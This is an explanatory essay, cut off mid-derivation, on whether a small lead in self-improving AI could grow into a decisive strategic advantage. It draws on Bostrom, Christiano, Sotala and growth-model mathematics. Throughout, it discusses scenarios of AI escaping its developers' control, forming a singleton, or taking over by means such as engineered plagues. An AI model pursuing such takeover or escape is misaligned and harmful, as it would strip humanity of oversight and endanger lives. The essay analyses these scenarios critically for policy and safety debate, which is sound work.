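# Can a small lead in self-improving AI become dominance over all rivals?

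## What the claim says and what it assumes

A decisive strategic advantage (DSA) is a lead in technology and other resources so large that its holder could dominate the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which argued that the first project to build rapidly self-improving AI might pull far enough ahead to gain one. The idea has since spread from philosophy to American AI policy, where it underlies much of the talk of a "race" with China.

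Suppose two companies build AI, and one stays three months behind the other, so its systems can do in three months what the leader's can do today. While people do the research, the gap means little. If AI capability doubles once a year, the leader is about 19 percent ahead, and most customers would not notice. Then the leader's AI gets good enough to take over the research, and progress speeds up until capability doubles every month. It now doubles three times in three months, so the leader's AI is eight times as capable as the follower's. The follower is still only three months behind, but before it matches the leader's current system, the leader may have used that system to break into the follower's computers, design weapons that no army can counter and put itself in a position to overrule everyone else, including governments. The numbers are invented to illustrate the claim that a small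 lead can become dominance through this sequence of events.

In this example, the time lead stays at three months, which is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's present level. The capability lead, measured at a given moment, grows: the leader's AI goes from 19 percent more capable than the follower's to eight times as capable. Much of the disagreement over whether a few months could matter is about how much the capability lead can grow while the time lead stays fixed, and that depends on how sharply progress accelerates.

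A small lead would grow through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does part or all of the research that produces better AI, which then does more of that research. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, an online essay on the history of the idea, traces it to the statistician I. J. Good, who suggested in 1965 that a sufficiently intelligent machine would be better than people at designing its successor. Good called the runaway growth that would follow an intelligence explosion. Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the process was starting across the industry and had made AI advance "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026. Recursive self-improvement comes in degrees. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reproduces a passage in which Amodei puts mundane uses,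 such as AI that writes code for filtering data, at one end of a spectrum. At the other end, which Amodei says AI has not yet reached, models build their own successors with no human intervention or understanding.

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* calls a takeoff fast if it takes hours to weeks and slow if it takes months to years. The paper argues that takeoff from today's language models will probably be slow, because each new model needs a lengthy training run. It argues that this makes a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) less likely, because several projects could take off at the same time.

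### Having the advantage, using it, and who has it

Under Bostrom's definition, the holder of a decisive strategic advantage has advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Mateusz, a researcher who wrote on the US-China race for the group Convergence Analysis, quotes this wording from Bostrom's book. Bostrom treated whether the holder would go through with it as a separate question.

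*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* disputes Bostrom's definition. It counts an advantage as decisive only if its holder has both the ability and the "plausible political will" to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own. Its example is a bioweapon that kills 99 percent of humanity and spares an immune few, which a terrorist group might be willing to use but a democracy never would. This test is sensible for particular weapons, but Bostrom's definition is better suited to the broader question of whether a small lead can become dominance at all, because an election or a coup can change what a government is willing to do without changing its technology.

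The leader could use its advantage without going to war. If a capability still works after rivals learn of it, as nuclear weapons do, threatening to use it may be enough. A capability that works only while it is secret helps its holder only if it is used, and the same author considers secret capabilities more harmful for that reason. The leader could also offer its rivals a settlement instead of conquering them. Bostrom's word for the possible end state, a singleton, covers any world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, whether that is a treaty body or an emperor.

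Dominance could belong to a company, a state or the AI itself, and these are very different outcomes. Companies have the models and the people who understand them. Adam Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes private laboratories as increasingly rivaling nation-states in power and reach. But a company's data centers and staff are on some government's territory, within reach of its police. To dominate, the company would have to win over that government, or prepare in secret and act before anyone noticed. A state already has an army but lacks the model unless it takes control of the laboratory. The former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that Washington would do this to some extent.

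If the AI escapes its makers' control, neither the leader nor its rivals have won anything. *The Problem* (2024) reports that the research scientists at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superhuman AI, think building smarter-than-human AI this decade would end in "an unprecedented catastrophe".

### Six conditions

For a small lead to become dominance by a particular company or state, six things have to be true.

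1. AI speeds up AI research strongly enough. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, lay out the reasoning that proponents give. Once AI does most of the research, human experts no longer set the pace, and if chips or energy run short, AI may ease the shortage by designing better chips. Any gap between leader and follower could then only grow. That last step needs more than fast progress. Under steady exponential growth with a fixed time lead, the leader stays ahead by a constant ratio, and the ratio widens only while growth itself is accelerating.

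2. The leader starts ahead, and ahead in the abilities that matter. This is less simple than a ranking of models suggests. Elliot Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, wants the United States to win and still concedes that China leads in open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

3. The leader's gains do not spread quickly. Ideas and technology reach followers through publication, sale, imitation, hiring and theft, a process known as diffusion. A follower who can copy the leader's best method within weeks gets most of the benefit without doing the work.

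4. The capability lead turns into power. Somebody has to convert better AI into things that rivals cannot resist. Amadori and colleagues collect the usual candidates: cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation, coordinated drone swarms, missile defenses good enough to undo nuclear deterrence, and automated industry that multiplies production.

5. Rivals cannot stop the leader, or choose not to. A state that expects to lose everything has a strong motive to sabotage or strike the leading project early, while it still can.

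6. The leader stays united and in control of its AI. Amadori and colleagues call the belief in control central to the whole position, and add that a state which "wins" might not manage to keep its own internal stability.

The fourth condition is especially demanding between nuclear powers. Deterrence works because a country that has suffered a devastating first strike can still hit back. This requires that its leaders be able and willing to order the retaliation, that enough missiles or submarines survive to carry it out, and that the blow hurt the attacker in a way the attacker cares about. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* points out that a retaliatory strike can still deter a country whose advantage leaves all of this intact. To escape deterrence, that country would have to turn superhuman ability at mathematics or programming into, say, a way of finding every submarine.

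The claim requires all six conditions, so it is less likely to be true than any one of them alone. If each had an 80 percent chance of being true and they were independent, the chance of all six being true would be about 26 percent. But they are clearly not independent. A sharp enough speed-up would leave little time for secrets to leak or rivals to react, so someone who is confident of the first condition has reason to be more confident of the third and the fifth. A speed-up does not obviously make the sixth more likely, and it may well make control harder.

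### Partial, temporary or shared

Critics rarely deny that a lead in AI has some value, but they argue that the advantage would be partial, temporary or shared. Each of these objections applies to a different condition of the dominance claim.

A lead in AI may bring only a partial advantage, making the leader richer or stronger without letting it dictate terms. This objection mostly denies that capability turns into power. Mateusz points to the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, which the United States failed to win although it was the stronger side, and to North Sentinel Island, whose few inhabitants have driven off visitors with stone-age technology. These examples show that superiority does not guarantee obedience. They show less about decisive strategic advantage, because halting a rival's AI program is a smaller job than remaking its society, and because arrows would presumably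 not stop an outside power with something vital at stake on North Sentinel. *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues more generally that winning the race guarantees no economic, social or military benefit without a "theory of victory", an account of how better AI leads to the result the winner wants. Building a new weapon also takes experiments, energy and time, and fitting it into an existing military takes more. The objection is stronger if AI speeds up research only modestly, because the leader then has only a small capability lead to convert into power.

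The advantage is temporary if the follower catches up before the leader can act on it. Critics argue that the leader can't keep its gains to itself, because secrets leak, staff change jobs, and competitors learn from released products. They may also doubt that AI speeds up research enough, because if progress slows after an initial burst, the follower closes the gap when it reaches the same plateau. A short lead matters only if the leader can do something decisive before the follower catches up, and proponents have always claimed that it could.

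In a shared advantage, two or more parties hold comparable power. That happens if nobody starts clearly ahead, as in a slow takeoff where several projects are about equally advanced, or if rivals can make credible enough threats to force the leading project to bargain. It can also happen inside the leading country, when a company and its government each hold part of what the other needs. Mateusz thinks a race without a decisive winner could leave the United States and China in something like a nuclear standoff, both worse off than if neither had raced.

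The objection that humans will lose control does not fit any of the three. MIRI's researchers expect AI to be strong enough to dominate, but they object that the AI would be in control rather than humans.

### Who relies on the claim

Amadori and colleagues use "dominance doctrine" for the view that the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI will gain an overwhelming lead in AI research, turn it into a DSA, and use that to neutralize its opponents. They contrast it with two others. Adherents of the "extinction doctrine" accept most of its claims about speed and power but reject the assumption of control. Adherents of the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over much human work without giving any actor military technology that prevails over all others, so they in effect deny the fourth condition.

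The claim began to gain influence in Washington in 2024. Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* argued that in a rapid intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive". The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most human tasks. According to Mateusz, the journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that the commission cited no evidence that the Chinese government was seeking such AI to gain a decisive advantage.

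In 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan described "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and Amodei, arguing for export controls on chips, wrote that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage". On September 13, 2026, the day after Amodei called on the industry to slow down, reporters asked President Trump about a slowdown, and he said he wanted to keep the American lead over China "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). Garekar (2026) reported in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that leading figures at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google favored a coordinated slowdown, while the president's allies dismissed their worries as overblown or self-serving.

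People who want to slow AI development also accept part of the claim. Amodei's September proposal was meant to buy time without giving up the American lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would go much further and pause AI research as soon as possible to seek a deal with China. But if the talks failed and China kept racing, Lifland would resume "as slowly as possible without losing to China". None of these statements strictly requires a DSA, since a government could fear a rival's lead in AI as it fears a rival's lead in submarines. But their urgency comes from the fear of losing outright and permanently, which does depend on the lead being decisive.

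On the other side, Stefan Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot just stop while China continues. But he asks how a marginal advantage on a frontier model becomes military domination, and why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make factories, alliances and logistics irrelevant. Segal accepts that superintelligence would transform geopolitics but denies that superintelligence is a given. *Superpowers and AGI*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), leaves the outcome open and offers a framework for how Washington or Beijing might gain or lose influence as such AI arrives.

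Public debate often conflates four questions that Mateusz separates: whether AI could give a superpower a DSA in principle, whether the United States could get one soon enough to justify the cost, whether American dominance would be good, and whether racing for it is wise once rivals react. The six conditions concern only what could happen, so a person could accept all six and still think racing is a terrible idea.

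Evidence on the conditions comes from conceptual argument, mathematical models, simulated economies, historical cases of large technological leads, measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research, and strategic analysis and exercises. Each kind of evidence addresses only some of the conditions. For example, a growth model can show when a capability lead widens, but not whether a government would obey the company that holds the lead.

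## Bostrom's argument that the first project could dominate

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

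The claim about design follows from the definition, but the explosion does not. Suppose the machine builds a successor 10 percent better than itself, the successor builds one 5 percent better, the next gain is 2.5 percent, and so on, with each gain half the last. Every machine is better than its maker, but none is ever more than 22 percent better than the first. An explosion happens only if the gains do not shrink this quickly, and much of the later dispute is about whether they would.

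Good wrongly expected someone to build such a machine before the end of the twentieth century, but that error about timing has no bearing on whether an explosion would follow once the machine was built. Good also called the machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. An article in Gizmodo pointed out that people who quote the passage often leave out this condition. Good imagined a single machine, with no rival project a few months behind.

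### The argument in steps

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, took up both the speed of the explosion and the rivals. Chapter 4 is about how fast machines would go from human level to far beyond it, and chapter 5 is about whether one project would come out far ahead of the others. Bostrom does not number the steps, but the two chapters together run roughly like this:

1. Once a machine reaches human level, making it smarter will probably not be very hard, and may even get easier for a while.
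2. The effort that goes into improving it will grow, first because people put in more money and talent, and later because the machine does most of the work.
3. From 1 and 2, the climb from human level to far beyond all of humanity will probably take months or years, and possibly only days.
4. Competing projects will rarely be level, and the leader will typically be months or a few years ahead.
5. The leader can keep its gains from spreading for long enough, which may get easier as the gap grows.
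6. From 3, 4 and 5, one project could reach superintelligence while its nearest rival is still far below it.
7. A project that controls the only superintelligence in the world would probably have a decisive strategic advantage (DSA).
8. The holder could use the advantage to form a singleton, and an AI would be more likely than a human organization to do so.

Bostrom qualifies nearly every step with "probably" or "might", and he warns in the preface that many points in the book are probably wrong. The eight steps therefore make dominance a serious possibility, but they fall far short of showing that it is the default.

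### Effort divided by difficulty

Bostrom writes the speed of improvement as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled design effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom calls the formula "merely qualitative", since none of its three quantities has agreed units, but it splits the question of speed into two easier ones.

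One question is whether improvement gets harder near human level. It might, because people usually pick the easy gains first. Bostrom's counterexample is a jigsaw puzzle, which starts easy with the corners and edges, gets harder in the middle and becomes easy again near the end. Progress might also depend on one missing insight, in which case a system could jump past human level as soon as somebody finds it. *Superintelligence 7* (Grace 2014), a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who never saw a choice of overall design make a huge difference compared with getting many details right in his nine years as an AI researcher, though that experience had ended two decades earlier.

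Bostrom also expects an overhang, a stock of unused resources that a human-level system could suddenly exploit. The world might already have enough computers to run vast numbers of copies of the system. Or a system might learn to read as well as a ten-year-old, but at machine speed, and master the Library of Congress within weeks.

This part of the argument is less convincing now than when Bostrom made it. In an earlier session of the reading group, *Superintelligence 6*, a participant objected that the world had probably used up both overhangs already, and that they were one-off events anyway. Language models support the objection about reading, because they acquire their abilities by training on much of the Internet and so would not have a large body of unread text left to learn from at human level. As for computers, Bostrom concedes that the first human-level system might come from a large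 project that already runs on expensive supercomputers, and such a project could not cheaply buy a thousand times more computing power.

Bostrom's case rests mostly on the effort that goes into improving the system. This effort comes from the system itself, the project's staff and the wider world. The system contributes little at first, but at a point Bostrom calls the crossover, it begins to contribute more than the other two combined. From then on, any gain in its capability also increases the effort behind the next improvement.

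Bostrom works through two cases. In one, difficulty stays constant at k, and the system puts all its intelligence I into improving itself. Then dI/dt = I/k, so intelligence grows exponentially. Bostrom thinks the doubling time could be seconds in some scenarios.

In the other case, a constant outside effort c has been doubling the system's capability every 18 months. Steady effort can produce steady doublings only if difficulty falls as capability rises, so Bostrom sets difficulty at 1/I. Adding the system's own effort gives dI/dt = (c + I) × I. After the crossover, when the two sources of effort are equal, the next doubling takes 7.5 months instead of 18. The system is a thousand times more capable after 17.9 months, and the formula reaches infinity at month 18. Physical limits would stop the growth before then.

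Bostrom claims that growth after the crossover is explosive "under a fairly wide range" of assumptions about difficulty, but difficulty does not rise in either worked case. If difficulty rises in proportion to intelligence, then dI/dt = I/(kI) = 1/k, and the system gains the same fixed amount every month. An AI could then do all of its own research and still improve slowly. Grace set out the chapter's argument semi-formally in *Superintelligence 6* but did not think it held, and asked readers whether that was unfair to Bostrom.

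Grace also asked why intelligence should explode when invested money only grows steadily. A participant answered that a mind improving its own design would be an entirely new kind of investment, and that modern economic growth, which seems steady to us, would look explosive to a premodern society. The answer makes an explosion easier to imagine, but it is not evidence about how quickly further improvements become harder.

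### Two projects on the same climb

Bostrom's takeoff starts when a machine intellectually matches an ordinary adult who has the information and tools available in a developed country. It ends at "strong superintelligence", a level vastly above the combined intellect of humanity. A fast takeoff takes minutes, hours or days (or weeks, in chapter 5), a moderate one takes months or years, and a slow one takes decades or centuries. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* calls a takeoff of months to years slow, but Bostrom calls it moderate and did not think it ruled out dominance.

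If takeoff is fast, the first project would almost certainly complete it before any other project began. If it is slow, several projects would probably advance together, with none overwhelmingly ahead. A moderate takeoff could go either way, and would give outsiders some chance to respond through existing institutions but no time to build new ones. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* raises a similar concern, that an intelligence explosion would force people to make decisions much faster than their institutions can.

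Bostrom argues that when two projects' takeoffs overlap, what matters is how close together they finish. Suppose takeoff lasts a year, with nine months to the crossover and three more to strong superintelligence, and the leader starts six months before the follower. The leader then finishes in month 12, three months before the follower reaches the crossover. Bostrom thinks this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage and the chance to disable its competitors, even though the two takeoffs overlap by six months.

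The example works because the leader's six-month lead is longer than the three months between the crossover and the end. If the lead were only two months, the follower would be a month past its own crossover when the leader finished, and would also be improving explosively. It would still be behind, perhaps far behind, but it would have had its own superhuman research effort for a month.

In the example, the follower also learns nothing from the leader. Bostrom acknowledges that imitation helps laggards, much as cyclists benefit from riding behind others. But a project that falls too far behind may lose this benefit because it can no longer understand the leader's discoveries or lacks the systems to use them. A leader far enough ahead might also be able to stop leaks or sabotage its competitors. If AI does the work, the leader has no disgruntled employees for rivals to poach or bribe. Bostrom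 concedes in a footnote, however, that an AI is software, so a thief could carry it out on a portable memory device.

Bostrom bases his estimate of the gap on a table of past technology races, in which the nearest follower was between one month and five years behind. He argues that even a rival who watches the leader closely may need many months to change approach. One member of Grace's group questioned this, since a government with access to the leader's code could run it. Another replied that the government would need time to accept that its own approach had lost, and that the code might not suit its computers.

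Another difficulty, which Grace raised, is that most of the leader's improvement before the crossover comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. In Bostrom's example, this would hold for the first nine of the leader's twelve months, so nearly all of the separation has to come from the last three.

### From advantage to singleton

A project with a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) might not use it. Bostrom notes that the United States may have had something like a DSA when it alone had nuclear weapons, but did not try to take over the world. He gives several reasons why human organizations hold back and argues that each might apply less strongly to an AI.

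People and states usually value each additional unit of a resource less than the last. Few people would stake everything they own on a coin toss that might double it, and a state will not risk all its territory for a 10 percent chance of ten times as much. An AI might not value additional resources any less as it gained more. People also follow moral rules or settle for outcomes that are good enough, and they know that revolutions often fail to deliver what the revolutionaries wanted. A superintelligence might do neither, and it could foresee the results of its actions more clearly.

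Conspirators also have to worry about each other. If sixty people out of a hundred seize power from the other forty, thirty-five of the sixty could then push out the remaining twenty-five, and twenty of those thirty-five could push out the other fifteen. Anyone in the original hundred therefore has a reason to leave the rules alone. A single AI with one set of goals does not have this problem.

The last reason is that a takeover might do far less harm. Conquest by nuclear war would have been monstrous even for a country with a monopoly on the bomb. But with a large enough technological lead, a country might disarm all the others at the press of a button without killing anybody, or persuade their people to give up their weapons.

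Some of these reasons would remain if a government or company kept control of its AI. Acting would be easier and the outcome more predictable, but the people in charge would still have consciences, limited appetites and reasons to fear one another. Bostrom acknowledges this last problem in a footnote and adds that new ways of making binding promises might solve it. So the argument that an advantage would lead to a singleton is stronger for an AI acting on its own than for the governments that now talk about winning.

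Members of Grace's group debated whether a singleton could find and remove every hidden rival system. One answer was that it wouldn't need to, as long as it had a head start and could limit how powerful the others became.

### Whether one project could outweigh the world

In a guest section of Grace's post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued against the idea that a small group could outpace everyone else. He wrote that new technologies usually spread because inventors gain more by selling them than by hoarding them. Even a group with an advantage does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined, unless the advantage is large enough to make up for the group's small size. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become roughly 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely.

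One participant replied that a project may not need most of the world's output to dominate it, only more strength than the relevant armies, and that stealing resources can be faster than earning them. Christiano answered that a thousandfold gain would still leave the team smaller than the world's militaries, and that governments would sooner seize a very rich firm's assets than let the firm seize theirs. Years later Daniel Kokotajlo, now known for his forecasts of AI progress, pointed out in the same thread that a takeover could look like a war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them, rather than a war between robots and humans.

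Kokotajlo's reply is better, because a faction brings its own army and factories. Christiano's number also depends on the size of the project. A project that spends $1 billion needs a 10,000-fold gain to reach $10 trillion, while one that spends $100 billion needs a hundredfold gain. Christiano did allow one exception. If the capacity to do AI research suddenly became the most valuable thing in the world, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources could end up with 90 percent before anyone had reacted. So Christiano and Bostrom agree that a very fast change could produce a DSA, but disagree about how likely such a change is.

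Grace's own objection would hold even if the change were fast. AI could outperform all of humanity combined without anybody dominating, if its many copies work for different owners. A technology usually ends up with many owners when its inventor sells it. Bostrom's conclusion requires the leading project to keep its best AI to itself, and a company with investors to satisfy may not want to.

### Distance from rivals, and who is in control

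Many advocates of a race think some level of AI would give whoever reaches it first power over everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that such a level exists. Very advanced AI might well dominate a rival who has only today's AI. But if capability came in numbered levels, it is much less obvious that level 30 would dominate level 29. Dominance may require a larger gap, such as level 30 against level 15. They think a gap like that would be hard to open, because followers can copy the leader's products, steal its models or sabotage its data centers.

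This weakens the finish-line picture more than it weakens Bostrom's argument, because Bostrom also asks how close together the projects are when they emerge from takeoff. He would answer that the gap can widen very quickly, because the same lead in time becomes a larger lead in capability once progress speeds up.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that even an intelligence explosion might leave nobody with a DSA, because a DSA requires some person or group to stay in control of the leading AI. An explosion is fast and leaves little room for caution, which makes losing control more likely. Bostrom could accept this, since in his account the AI itself can dominate. But it is a serious problem for anyone who wants a particular country to win, because the speed that is supposed to create the country's lead also makes the country more likely to lose control of the AI.

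They then describe the race as a game between two powers, each of which can race or refrain. The table gives one side's payoffs, and only their ranking matters.

| Outcome for one side | As advocates of racing see it | After adding the risks of racing | After also doubting dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both refrain | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Refrains while the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

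Advocates see this as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if both refrained. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first cut the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1, because racing adds risks such as nuclear instability and leaves less time for safety research. This change alone doesn't alter either side's best choice. They then cut the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because winning may not bring dominance. Racing and refraining now have the same payoff if the rival refrains, and they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

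That is true only in the strict sense. Racing is still never worse than refraining, and it is better, by 1 to 0, if the rival races. The result also depends on how much the payoff is cut. Lowering it from 4 to 3.5 would reflect the same doubts and leave racing strictly better.

Their stronger argument is that the table holds the rival's choice fixed, although racing makes a rival more likely to race. If the numbers were real quantities, refraining would have the higher expected payoff as long as it cut the rival's chance of racing by more than a third. They also leave out of the table the possibility that human extinction is worse than a rival's victory. If the payoff for mutual racing were below 0, refraining would be better even against a rival who races.

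### An advantage large enough for catastrophe

Kaj Sotala (2016), in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, argues that an AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage with much less than the intelligence explosion Bostrom describes. A hard (fast) takeoff would be enough, but a small edge in one offensive skill might also be enough if attack is easier than defense in that area. In Sotala's example, an AI that is very good at biological warfare and moderately good at logistics releases deadly plagues, then rebuilds with drone factories it bought legally.

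The lead an AI needs depends on its goals. An AI that cares only about calculating digits of pi could take over by means that ruin the world, as long as it could keep the electricity on afterward. One that wants living people to be happy would need a gentler method, which probably takes more skill.

Sotala later proposed a weaker threshold, a major strategic advantage, which is enough to cause a catastrophe for human society. An AI that destroyed both civilization and itself would have had a major strategic advantage but not a decisive one. The weaker threshold is sensible for anyone whose main worry is disaster, because an AI can do irreversible harm without taking control.

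The weaker notion, however, counts against Bostrom's conclusion that a leader could dominate. Unlike dominance, the ability to cause a catastrophe can be held by two parties at once. Even a follower that is far behind can bargain by threatening a catastrophe if it is able to cause one, unless the leader can disarm it first or does not care about the damage. If causing a catastrophe takes only a small edge in one skill, a leader will find it harder to get so far ahead that nobody can threaten it.

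### Logic and quantities

The outcome of Bostrom's six-month example depends on when the crossover happens. If the lead is still six months and the takeoff still lasts a year, but the crossover comes in month four instead of month nine, the follower crosses over in month 10 and is two months into its own explosion when the leader finishes. We can work out what follows from each timing, but we can't learn which timing to expect by reasoning about the concept of intelligence.

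The same goes for the difficulty of improving a human-level AI. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who takes Good's thesis seriously, identified the key issue as "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more intelligence a system gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. He noted that hardly anyone had tried to analyze the thesis formally. Bostrom thought economic growth theory could offer useful concepts here but not authoritative forecasts. Argument also cannot establish how large a gap dominance requires. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum chose levels 30 and 15 only as an illustration, and if the necessary gap is five levels instead of fifteen, a much shorter lead would be enough.

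## How self-improvement changes the gap between two projects

Bostrom's fraction leaves open how the difficulty of improving AI changes as the AI gets better. People who model the question mathematically usually pack the answer into one exponent. Let A be the level that AI has reached on some measure. Its speed of improvement, dA/dt, depends on A itself, because better AI does more of the research:

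dA/dt = k × A^r

AI improves at a speed of k × A^r, where A is its present level, k is a constant and r is the returns parameter. If r = 1, doubling A doubles the speed, so the growth rate in percent per month stays the same. If r = 1.5, doubling A makes progress 2.8 times as fast and raises the growth rate by 41 percent. If r = 0.5, doubling A makes progress only 1.4 times as fast and lowers the growth rate by 29 percent.

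Bostrom's case of constant difficulty corresponds to r = 1, and the case of falling difficulty comes close to r = 2 once the system supplies most of the effort. If difficulty rises in step with intelligence, r = 0, and *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) uses this case to argue that an intelligence explosion need not happen.

Starting from level A0 at time 0, the equation has three kinds of solution:

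- If r is below 1, A = [A0^(1−r) + (1−r)kt]^(1/(1−r)). Growth is slower than exponential. With r = 0.5, A grows roughly as the square of time.
- If r = 1, A = A0 × e^(kt), which is ordinary exponential growth.
- If r is above 1, A = A0 / (1 − t/t*)^(1/(r−1)), where t* = 1/((r−1) × k × A0^(r−1)). This is hyperbolic growth, and the curve turns vertical at the date t*, its asymptote.

Taken literally, the hyperbola makes A infinite at t*. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field believes this will happen. Modelers expect some limit to take effect before t*, and they use the hyperbola because it might fit much of the growth up to that point.

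### Two projects on the same path

Suppose a follower is on the same path three months behind the leader, with the same k and r, and nothing passes between the two projects through papers, hires or theft. The equation doesn't depend on the date, so both projects improve at the same rate when they reach the same level. The follower therefore repeats the leader's history three months late, and the time lead stays at three months whatever r is.

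The capability lead depends on how many doublings fit into the three months between the two projects. If capability doubles every six months, the leader stays 1.41 times as capable as the follower. If doublings come faster and faster, this ratio grows without limit, and if they slow down, it shrinks towards 1, or parity.

When the leader's percentage lead shrinks, it can shrink slowly. With r = 0.5 and growth that starts at 8.3 percent a month, the leader is 31 percent ahead at first, 19 percent ahead after a year and 4 percent ahead after ten years. The difference A(leader) − A(follower), however, grows more than sixfold over those ten years. The ratio is the better guide if the two projects' AIs compete directly, for instance to attack and defend the same computer networks. But some abilities may arrive all at once when A passes a threshold, in which case the leader has them alone for three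 months at any value of r.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) applies the same reasoning to whole national economies.

### A three-month lead with r = 1.5

The following numbers are an illustration and not a forecast. Let r = 1.5, and let the leader be 24 months from its asymptote. The ratio of the leader's level to the follower's at month t is then

[(27 − t) / (24 − t)]²

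because the leader has 24 − t months left and the follower has 27 − t, and because the exponent 1/(r−1) equals 2. The table sets the leader's level at month 0 to 1. Its last column belongs to a follower with half the leader's k, a case taken up below.

| Month | Leader's level | Follower's level | Ratio | Ratio if the follower has half the k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.79 | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| 12 | 4 | 2.56 | 1.56 | 3.06 |
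| 18 | 16 | 7.1 | 2.25 | 9 |
| 21 | 64 | 16 | 4 | 30 |
| 23 | 576 | 36 | 16 | 240 |

The gap changes little in the first year. The leader's lead grows from 27 to 56 percent, which is close to the 41 percent it would have under exponential growth with a six-month doubling time. Anyone watching the ratio would see little to worry about until quite late, because a tenfold lead arrives only about six weeks before the asymptote and a hundredfold lead about ten days before it.

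The date of the asymptote depends heavily on r. The leader in the table starts out growing 8.3 percent a month. With that start, the asymptote would be five years away if r = 1.2 and ten years away if r = 1.1. In the pure equation, any lead grows without limit if r is above 1, even a lead of one day, but a modest r leaves years in which something else can change.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses a related model with a finite scale, on which 0 marks AI that automates machine learning engineering and 1 marks AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to go from 0 to 1 and reaches the halfway point after about 15. A follower that starts three months later on the same path and learns nothing from the leader would be about 4 percent of the scale behind when it starts, and about half the scale behind when the leader finishes. Gan's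 timetable comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so the figures are a better guide to the shape of the effect than to its size.

### A slower follower

A follower may have the same r but a smaller k, for instance because it has fewer chips. With half the leader's k, it takes twice as long to pass through every stage. In the illustration, the follower's asymptote comes at month 54 instead of month 27, and by month 23 the leader is 240 times as capable as the follower instead of 16 times.

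The time lead is no longer constant either. At month 0 the follower is where the leader was three months earlier, but it needs six months to reach the leader's month-0 level. After a year it needs 18 months to reach the level the leader has by then. The lead grows by one month every month, and this holds for any r, because halving k makes the follower go through the same growth at half the speed.

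Here "three months behind" can mean two things. Gan distinguishes the calendar lag, the time since the leader was at the follower's present level, from the time lead, the time the follower would need to catch up if the leader stopped. The two are equal when both projects have the same k, but after one year the slow follower's calendar lag is 9 months and the leader's time lead is 18 months. Comparisons that match today's follower with an older model of the leader's measure the calendar lag, so they understate how long a slower follower would need to catch up.

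If growth is exponential (r = 1), the ratio between the leader's level and that of a follower with half the leader's k doubles each time the follower's level doubles. If r is below 1, the ratio settles at a fixed value (4 if r = 0.5), so the leader's proportional advantage is permanent but limited.

A follower that improves itself faster can quickly erase a head start. In the illustration, one that starts three months behind with twice the leader's k overtakes the leader at month 3 and reaches its own asymptote at month 13.5.

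### Where r and k come from

The most common derivation starts from a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, known as semi-endogenous growth theory. Ord sets out the steps. In Jones's model, new ideas depend on the amount of research labor L and on the ideas already found, A:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

The constant δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1. When it is below 1, doubling the number of researchers working at the same time less than doubles their output, because some duplicate each other's work. The exponent β is positive, which allows for ideas getting harder to find as the easy ones run out.

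If the research staff stays the same size, the exponent on A is 1 − β, which is below 1. Progress slows in percentage terms, and only a growing staff can keep it exponential. AI changes this because the staff itself then depends on A. Let A measure computational efficiency, meaning how much AI work a given chip can do, and let C be the amount of compute (chips and the time they run) that the project devotes to research. The amount of AI labor is then L = C × A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

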